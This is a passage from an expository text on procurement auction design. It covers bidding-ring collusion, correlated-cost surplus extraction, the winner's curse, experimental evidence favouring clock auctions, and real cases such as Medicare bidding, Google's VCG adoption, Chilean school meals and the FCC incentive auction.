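A reserve of 37 is best if the buyer is certain that all three suppliers collude. It does better than a reserve of 50 if the chance that they collude is above one-third, but it leaves the job undone twice as often.

Switching to pay-as-bid has a drawback too, because suppliers must again guess what their rivals will do, and the lowest-cost supplier may lose if their cost distributions differ. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, propose telling bidders less about each other. Many rings collect money only from the member that wins. If the auctioneer doesn't reveal who has registered, a member may be able to win under another name and avoid paying the ring. Other members foresee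 this, so the ring may never form.

Bidding rings sometimes fail because the winner won't share. In 1985, three timber companies agreed that one of them would win a US government sale and divide the logs with the others. That company won the sale but never divided the logs, and the head of one of the other companies became the government's main witness.

Rules that require a minimum number of bidders can also lead firms to fake competition. Russian auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders. Many auctions with exactly two bidders ended after a single bid, which suggests that one firm had registered twice or had asked another to register. Two-bid rules like those in the Czech Republic and China could encourage the same trick.

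Secrecy makes it easier for the auctioneer to cheat, although automated bidding can reduce that risk. Secrecy also does little against firms that collude across many markets for years, as the members of the citric acid cartel did in the 1990s. If one firm breaks the agreement, the others can punish it in another market, so they don't depend on what one tender reveals.

### Correlated costs and side-bets

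Myerson's optimal auction assumes that suppliers' costs are independent. But contractors that hire from the same labour market and buy the same materials often have high costs at the same time. In theory, a buyer can use this correlation to take all of the suppliers' rent.

Myerson illustrated this with a seller and two bidders, each of whom values an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 100 with probability 1/3 and both are 10 with probability 1/3. Otherwise one is 10 and the other 100. A bidder therefore thinks that the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The seller has no use for the object and sells it as follows:

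| Reported values | Who gets the object | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | One bidder, at random | The winner pays 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | The bidder who reported 100 | The winner pays 100 and the loser pays 30 |
| Both 10 | One bidder, at random | The seller pays the winner 5 and the loser 15 |

In effect, the seller charges the winner its full reported value and requires any bidder who reports 10 to take a side bet, which pays that bidder 15 if the other reports 10 and costs it 30 if the other reports 100. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet has an expected value of $2/3 \times 15 - 1/3 \times 30 = 0$.

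A bidder with value 100 who reports 10 thinks the other bidder probably has a value of 100, so the bet is worth $1/3 \times 15 - 2/3 \times 30 = -15$ to them. Lying also gives the bidder a one-in-six chance of buying the object for 10, which is worth 15. The gain and the loss cancel, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

The seller's average revenue is

$$\tfrac13(100) + \tfrac13(100+30) - \tfrac13(5+15) = 70.$$

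This is also the average value of the object to whichever bidder values it more, so the bidders make no profit on average. An ordinary second-price auction would bring in 40. If the seller may never pay bidders, it can earn at most 66⅔, which it does by refusing to sell for less than 100.

This auction has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always report 10, so the seller gives away the object and pays out 20. Other versions of the payments avoid this. In procurement, a supplier that claimed a high cost would have to bet that its rivals would report high costs too.

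Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, found exactly when an auctioneer can take the whole surplus. When there are finitely many possible values and truthfulness need only be Bayesian, the condition is that a bidder's beliefs about its rivals at one value are never a weighted average of its beliefs at other values. If they were, no bet could be fair to an honest bidder with that value and unfavourable to bidders with every other value who might imitate it. Under a stronger condition, the auctioneer can take the whole surplus with honesty as a dominant strategy.

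McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the analysis to a large class of mechanisms and gave the condition under which rents can be made arbitrarily small. According to *Elicitability* (2025), their method adds a participation fee, made up of bets, to an ordinary mechanism. The fee's expected value equals the participant's expected profit. McAfee and Reny concluded that information rent, and the inefficiency that designers accept to reduce it, result from assuming independence.

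Few buyers could use such a scheme, because weak correlation requires enormous bets. Suppose a bidder in Myerson's example thought that the other had the same value with probability 51% instead of 67%. Someone who reported 10 would then have to risk losing about 560 to win about 540, in an auction for an object worth at most 100. A risk-averse bidder would refuse, and a small firm might go bankrupt instead of paying. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is also generally impossible if no bidder may end up with a loss.

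To set the bets, the auction's designer must also know precisely what bidders believe. If the bidder with value 10 thought the other had the same value with probability 60%, the original bet would cost it 3 on average and it would stay away. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) identified a more basic problem in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*. The scheme works only if a bidder's beliefs about the others reveal its own value. If two suppliers with different costs have the same beliefs about their rivals, no bet on the rivals' reports can distinguish them.

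A buyer can still make modest use of correlation, for example by basing each supplier's reserve price on the other suppliers' reports. Reporting true costs remains a dominant strategy because no supplier can influence its own reserve. Honest suppliers also never lose money.

### Common costs

Suppliers' costs can be correlated and still private, meaning that each supplier knows its own cost. But when contractors share a cost that they can only estimate, the winner tends to be one that underestimated it, a problem called the **winner's curse**. Suppose a job will cost any contractor 60, and each of five contractors independently estimates 50 or 70 with equal probability. If they bid their estimates in a second-price tender, the price is 53.75 on average, so the winner loses an average of 6.25. Bidding one's estimate is therefore no longer a dominant strategy.

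The revelation principle still holds. Myerson's optimal auction also still works in one case, where the initial estimates are independent and each bidder revises its own by adding a fixed function of every other bidder's estimate. The auctioneer then has to adjust the virtual values for these revisions. It must also know how large the revisions are, because they enter the payment formula. A mistake about their size, unlike a mistake about the distributions, can therefore give bidders a reason to lie.

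*Discovering Auctions* (Teytelboym, Li and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work of Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who developed much of the theory of common values. A frequent recommendation from that literature is to reveal as much information as possible during an auction, since bidders who learn from each other's bids need less of a safety margin. Marshall and Marx point out that this advice assumes there is no collusion. A buyer who follows it may also give a bidding ring the information it needs to police its members.

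## What experiments and real tenders show

The theory assumes that suppliers recognise what is in their interest and act on it. Researchers can test this most easily when honesty is a dominant strategy, because they don't need to know what anyone believes about their rivals. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns each subject a value for an object, or a cost of supplying it, and pays them their profits in cash, so the experimenter knows what each subject should bid.

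### Do people report truthfully?

In sealed second-price auctions, most people don't bid their true value. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, had business and economics students at the University of Houston bid for an object worth between \$0 and \$28.30 to each of them. With five bidders, 27% of bids were within five cents of the bidder's value and 67% were higher. With ten bidders, 58% were higher. Only 2 of the 21 subjects bid exactly their value for the last five rounds or more.

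Subjects who bid too high rarely lost money. The winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so with five bidders a subject had only a 5% chance of losing money in any one round. Kagel and Levin suggest that subjects thought a higher bid would improve their chance of winning without much effect on the price, and the results usually seemed to confirm this.

The subjects did respond to the pricing rule. About 90% of bids were below value when winners paid their own bids, and more than 80% were above value when winners paid the third-highest bid, as equilibrium theory predicts. So they understood roughly which way each rule should move their bids, but they missed the optimal bid in the second-price auction, where it is simply the bidder's value.

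Overbidding did less harm than its frequency suggests, because subjects added a roughly constant amount to their values. If everyone adds the same amount, the bidder with the highest value still wins. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examined the same data and found that the highest-value bidder won more often in later rounds, although overbidding remained just as common. It attributes the improvement to subjects learning to bid more like each other.

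Bidders bid much closer to their true values when they can watch the price change. In an earlier experiment that Kagel and Levin cite, the price rose on a clock and subjects chose when to drop out. They stayed in too long for a few rounds, then learned to leave at their value. A bidder who wins a clock auction at a price above its value always loses money, so it finds out about the mistake at once.

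### Why a clock is easier

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation based on how hard it is to see that a strategy is dominant. Take a supplier with a cost of 60 in a descending clock auction, where the buyer lowers the price until one supplier remains. At a price of 80, the supplier earns nothing if it quits, and it can't lose money if it stays and plans to quit at 60. Below 60, it can't make a profit by staying. The supplier can work this out without thinking about its rivals.

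In a sealed second-price tender, a supplier whose cost is 60 might earn nothing by reporting 60, while it could earn 30 by reporting 70 if the lowest rival report is 90. To see that reporting 70 is no better, the supplier has to notice that reporting 60 would also have earned it 30 in that case, and then repeat this reasoning for other possible rival reports. Li calls a strategy **obviously dominant** if, from the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is **obviously strategy-proof** if every participant has such a strategy.

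To test this idea, Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and divided them into 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions and the other half played ten ascending clock auctions. Each group then played ten more rounds of a variant in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to \$3, and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. The students were unlikely to have seen this variant before, so familiarity couldn't explain a difference between the formats.

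The table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which shows how far bidders' mistakes moved the price:

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| Random amount added | 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| Random amount added | 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |

The errors under sealed bids were large relative to the profit of only about \$4 that a winner who bid correctly could expect. Prices were 31 percentage points more likely to be within \$2 of the correct price in the standard clock auctions than under sealed bids.

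Li also proved that when each participant either wins or loses, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction. Li (2019) corrected the theorem for a corner case in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. The result covers descending-price procurement and allows different suppliers to see different prices, so a buyer that handicaps some suppliers can still use a clock. The same mechanisms suit a buyer that suppliers don't fully trust, because the buyer can run them using only promises that each supplier could catch it breaking.

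### Which part of the clock helps

Linchen Zhang (2026) points out in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that a clock auction also differs from a sealed one by breaking the decision into small comparisons. At each price, a supplier has to decide only whether to leave now or one step later. Leaving at 61 instead of 60 matters only if the last rival leaves between those prices, so the supplier has one case to consider. Li's experiment changed this and the other difference at the same time, so it couldn't separate their effects.

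Zhang uses a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) to separate the possible reasons why subjects make fewer errors in an ordinary clock auction than with sealed bids. In one treatment, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock act on them. This auction isn't obviously strategy-proof, because subjects still choose a single bid at the start, but it removed about half of the difference in errors. Letting subjects bid live removed another 12%, which wasn't statistically significant, and showing them when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%.

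If these results carry over to procurement, a buyer could collect sealed reports and still get much of the benefit of a clock auction by showing suppliers how the clock would have processed their reports. This would be easier to organise than having every firm online at once. Zhang notes that subjects may simply have learned from the feedback, in which case a firm that bids only once would gain little. Showing when rivals drop out is riskier if the buyer suspects a cartel.

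Zhang cites evidence that people misreport their preferences even in real matching systems where honesty is a dominant strategy and the stakes are high, not just in experiments where students play for small sums.

### A procurement experiment

In *How the Auction Design Influences Procurement Prices*, Ehrhart and Ott (2019) found that suppliers reported more than their costs, at the buyer's expense. This differs from overbidding in a sales auction, which hurts the bidder and benefits the seller. The equivalent mistake in procurement would be to report less than one's cost, which would benefit the buyer. The 288 subjects were divided into groups of three, and each group played one auction. In most treatments, each subject owned a good and could sell it to the buyer or keep its value, so a supplier's cost was the value it gave up by selling.

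In some groups, the three costs were known to their owners and equal to 212, 217 and 222. Bids had to be multiples of 5, so honest bidding would lead to a price of 215 or 220. In other groups, each supplier knew only that its cost was equally likely to be anywhere in a range 200 wide, centred on one of those three numbers. Average prices were as follows:

| Format | Costs known | Costs uncertain |
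|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | 235.8 | 235.0 |
| Descending clock | 220.4 | 225.4 |
| Clock that names a random current leader | not tested | 205.4 |
| Clock that names the first to accept as leader | 217.1 | 203.8 |

When costs were known, 21 of the 36 sealed bids were too high and only 2 were too low. Ehrhart and Ott suggest that suppliers may have asked for more than their costs because they were focused on making a profit. In a clock auction, such suppliers would eventually have to choose between a smaller profit and none, and might then see that the smaller profit is better. Ehrhart and Ott also cite an earlier experiment by Bernard that found the same upward error in sealed procurement auctions. Suppliers' mistakes under sealed bids raised the buyer's price by roughly 8%, which gives a buyer a more direct reason than a seller to prefer a clock auction.

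At each price, the last two formats told one supplier that it would win if nobody else accepted the next price. When costs were uncertain, this pushed the average price below the 215 or 220 that suppliers would have accepted if they cared only about average profit. Ehrhart and Ott attribute this to suppliers who, once told they are winning, start to think of the sale as already made and accept less to avoid losing it. The buyer saves money, but a real contractor that accepted a price below its expected cost might later cut corners or default. The experiment could not show this because it had no delivery stage.

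These averages are rough because each format had only twelve auctions. The subjects also had no chance to learn from a first attempt, unlike firms that bid every month.

Experienced business owners may behave differently, especially when they don't know what a contract is worth. Dillon and Tomaselli (2025), in *Licensed to Deal*, auctioned licences to sell seed, fertiliser and other farm supplies at village fairs in Mali. Eight to ten dealers competed for two licences in each auction. Average bids were 61% lower in open auctions than in sealed ones, and their variance was 67% lower.

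The dealers were unsure how much the villagers would buy, so nobody could tell which bids were truthful. The open format may have corrected excessive optimism, or dealers may have copied the first ones to drop out. Either way, the result contradicts the usual advice that a seller earns more by letting bidders learn from each other. Dealers' average bids were also between 2.5 and 5 times lower when they actually had to pay than when they bid hypothetically.

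If suppliers share an uncertain cost, the same effect might occur in reverse, with firms leaving early because others have left, and the buyer would pay more. The case for a clock auction is therefore strongest when suppliers know their own costs.

### Do computed reserve prices pay?

The largest test of Myerson's reserve prices was in auctions selling advertising rather than in procurement. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2011), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, changed the minimum bids for several hundred thousand search phrases at Yahoo, which had previously set a minimum of 10 cents per click for every phrase. They estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for each phrase from past bids, calculated the best reserve, and moved the minimum part of the way towards it. A randomly chosen control group of phrases kept the 10-cent minimum.

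Yahoo tested the new reserve prices against a control group, and revenue rose by several per cent, a large sum for a search engine. The new reserves worked best for phrases that were valuable but attracted few bidders, as theory predicts. They were useful even though the estimates relied on a simple model of how advertisers bid. The savings reported earlier for California's bid preferences and for an Italian price floor came from simulated policies rather than real changes like Yahoo's.

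Applying this to procurement takes some care, because a government that rejects every bid for a bridge has to start the tender again, and it has far fewer past auctions to learn from than Yahoo does. Yahoo loses little if an advertising space stays empty for a moment, and it can correct a badly set reserve price the next day.

People who set reserves by judgement also tend to make systematic errors. In *Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?*, Davis, Katok and Kwasnica (2011) had laboratory subjects act as sellers and choose reserves for auctions with different numbers of bidders. The best reserve was the same in every case, but subjects set higher reserves when there were more bidders. A desire to avoid regret is one explanation that fits the data.

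The equivalent mistake for a buyer is to lower its maximum price, the reserve, when many firms bid. In the earlier example with five suppliers and a job worth 100, the buyer's average surplus was 67.2 with the best reserve of 50 and 66.7 with no reserve. A reserve of 30 reduces it to 63.9, worse than having no reserve, because one time in six no supplier can meet that price.

### Announcing a price cap or keeping it secret

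Auer, Friesen and MacKenzie (2026), in *A Secret Worth Keeping*, tested reserves, or price caps, in auctions like those used for conservation and carbon reduction, where the buyer spends a fixed budget on as many units as it can. Groups of four suppliers competed for a budget of \$100. Each supplier had five units to sell, at a cost per unit between \$0 and \$10, and the buyer paid winners what they bid. Some groups knew they faced a cap of \$7.07 per unit, some knew only that there was a cap between \$0 and \$10, and some had no cap. Each group played 20 rounds.

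Both kinds of cap significantly reduced what the buyer paid per unit, because the units it bought were cheaper to produce. Suppliers' rents rose as a proportion of production cost, though the increase was significant only when the cap was secret. In the model, caps instead reduce rents and leave efficiency unchanged. Suppliers with middling costs bid lower when they knew the cap than when it was secret.

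A buyer with a price cap therefore seems to do better by announcing it, at least in this kind of auction. In practice, the US Conservation Reserve Program used to keep its caps secret and now discloses them, while Australia's carbon-reduction scheme kept its cap secret for five years. The experiment can't show how high a buyer should set the cap, because the experimenters chose it so that all four suppliers' costs would fall below it a quarter of the time. The experiment was also small, with 64 subjects in the three main treatments.

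### Medicare's median price

From 2011, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, used competitive bidding in selected areas to set its prices for equipment such as wheelchairs and home oxygen supplies. The rules did not give suppliers an incentive to bid their true costs. Medicare accepted the lowest bidders until they had enough capacity to meet the expected need, then paid every winner the median of the winning bids. Winners could refuse the contract once they saw the price.

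Suppose the buyer needs three units, and five suppliers can each make one, at costs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If they bid their true costs, the three lowest bidders win and the buyer pays each of them the median winning bid, 20. The supplier with a cost of 30 then refuses to deliver, and the buyer gets only two units. If the buyer paid the lowest losing bid instead, the price would be 40, all three would deliver, and bidding one's true cost would be a dominant strategy.

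The right to refuse makes honest bidding even less likely. A supplier can bid zero to make sure it wins, then wait to see whether the price covers its cost. If everyone does this, the price is zero and nobody delivers. No supplier can do better by raising its own bid, because it would lose its place among the winners.

In *The CMS Auction*, Merlob, Plott and Zhang (2012) ran laboratory tests of the auction rules used by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. They compared the CMS median-price auction, in which bids were not binding, with one that paid the lowest losing bid. The CMS rules failed to produce competitive prices and left demand unmet. The alternative did significantly better on every measure of efficiency they used.

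The programme didn't collapse in practice. The agency reported that prices in the first nine areas were about a third below its old fee schedule. But officials had set those fees without competition, so almost any auction might have lowered them. The comparison doesn't show how much better another pricing rule would have done, or how many patients had trouble finding a supplier.

For contracts starting in 2021, Medicare set the price at the highest winning bid instead of the median. It also required bidders to post a \$50,000 bond for each area, which they could forfeit if they won with a low bid and then refused the contract. In the example, the price becomes 30, so the third supplier no longer has a reason to refuse. But that supplier could bid 39, win, and raise the price to 39, so suppliers can still gain by bidding above their costs. After receiving the bids, the agency cancelled 13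 of the 15 product categories because they didn't offer the savings it expected, and awarded contracts only for back and knee braces.

### Why Google waited ten years for VCG

An organisation may understand truthful pricing well and still decide against it. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) describes how Google almost adopted the VCG mechanism for search advertisements in 2002. Google's existing auction ranked advertisers by bid and charged each one the next bid below its own for each click.

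Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the second gets 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 5. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser pays the second's bid of 8 per click and gains 200. If it bid slightly below 8 instead, it would get the second position, pay 5 per click and gain 400. Under the VCG rule, the first advertiser pays for the harm it does to the others. The second advertiser loses 20 clicks worth 8 each, and the third loses 80 clicks worth 5 each. The first therefore pays 560, or 5.60 per click. It gains 440 and has no reason to lie.

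In one equilibrium of the old auction, the second advertiser bids 5.60 instead of 8, and Google's revenue is 960 under either rule. But if Google had switched to VCG while advertisers kept their old bids, the top price would have dropped to 5.12 and revenue to 912. Google shelved the plan partly because avoiding this drop would have required advertisers to raise their bids above what they were used to. The VCG auction was also harder to explain, and Google's engineers were busy with the existing system, which was growing fast.

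A buyer that switches from pay-as-bid to truthful pricing faces the same risk. If suppliers keep adding their usual markups, the buyer pays both the markups and the premium that truthful pricing requires.

In 2012, Google adopted a version of VCG for the advertisements it places on other websites. It wanted to vary their size and layout, and under the old rule advertisers would have had to rethink their bids for each layout. Under VCG, an advertiser can bid honestly and keep the same bid for every layout. Varian and Harris say the new system seemed to work well, but they give no figures. Facebook also used VCG for its advertisements. Both uses came after Rothkopf reported knowing of no commercial use of the mechanism.

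### Package bids for Chilean school meals

Chile's government buys about half a billion dollars' worth of school meals a year through an auction in which firms bid for packages of districts and winners are paid what they bid. A firm that saves nothing by combining districts can still exploit package bids by inflating its prices for single districts and offering a discount on a large package. The government may then choose the package even when several smaller firms could do the work for less.

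Kim, Olivares and Weintraub examined whether this happened. Each firm could submit thousands of bids, too many to explain individually, so they assumed that firms set their markups according to a few characteristics of a package, such as its size. They then estimated the costs at which the observed bids would have been the firms' best choice, much as Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong did for single contracts.

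"Measuring the Performance of Large-Scale Combinatorial Auctions: A Structural Estimation Approach" (Kim, Olivares and Weintraub, 2014) estimates that firms supplying school meals in Chile lowered their costs by about 5% when they served several districts together. Most of the discounts they offered on packages of districts therefore reflected real savings. Firms' profit margins were also about 5%, and the allocation was about 98% efficient, so the auction worked well even though its payment rule didn't give firms a reason to bid their true costs.

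VCG payments, calculated from the estimated costs, would have totaled about what the government actually paid. This is reassuring about VCG too, since it can overpay most in package auctions, as in the earlier example with two specialists. In Chile, many firms bid on overlapping packages, so the government could usually replace one winner without much extra cost.

The comparison relies on cost estimates that assume firms chose their markups well. If some firms bid carelessly, part of the estimated cost difference may be error. The result may not hold in a country with three or four meal suppliers.

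### Buying broadcast licences by descending clock

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought licences from television stations so it could sell the frequencies to mobile phone companies. Stations that didn't sell would move into the remaining channels. Teytelboym and colleagues describe this Incentive Auction, which Milgrom helped design, as a leading application of recent work on auctions and computation.

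Suppose three stations serve the same city, only one channel will remain, and the stations would give up broadcasting for \$40 million, \$60 million and \$90 million. The government offers each station \$100 million and gradually lowers the price. At \$90 million the third station leaves the auction and keeps broadcasting. It takes the only channel, so the government freezes the other two stations' prices and pays each \$90 million. VCG would pay them the same, but in this auction neither station reveals the lowest price it would have accepted.

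The real problem was much harder because stations in different cities can interfere with each other, and the rules prohibited millions of combinations of stations and channels. Before lowering a station's price, the software checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside those that had already quit. If it couldn't, or if the software failed to find an answer in time, the station's price froze and it became a winner. A failed search could make the government pay more than necessary, but it gave stations no reason to misreport.

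Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, explain that VCG is sensitive to error because its payments depend on small differences between the solutions of very large problems. The government paid about \$10 billion to 175 stations, or \$57 million each on average. A 1% error in a \$10 billion total is \$100 million, more than the average payment. The designers also wanted an auction that station owners could understand, since many had never bid in one. In the clock auction, an owner with one station only had to decide whether the current price was still acceptable. Li points out that clock auctions of this kind are obviously strategy-proof, whereas VCG can confuse bidders and be impossible to compute when the items interact.

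The government also made its demand depend on the price. It first tried to clear a larger block of frequencies, but the stations' prices came to about \$86 billion, far more than the phone companies were offering. It reduced its target three times before the phone companies' bids covered the stations' prices, and sold the smaller block for about \$19.8 billion.

Nobody ran a VCG auction alongside this one, so we can't tell from the result how much either format would have saved. The incentive to bid honestly was also guaranteed only for owners with a single station. A company with several could withhold one to raise the price of the others, as supplier A could by hiding its second unit under a uniform price.
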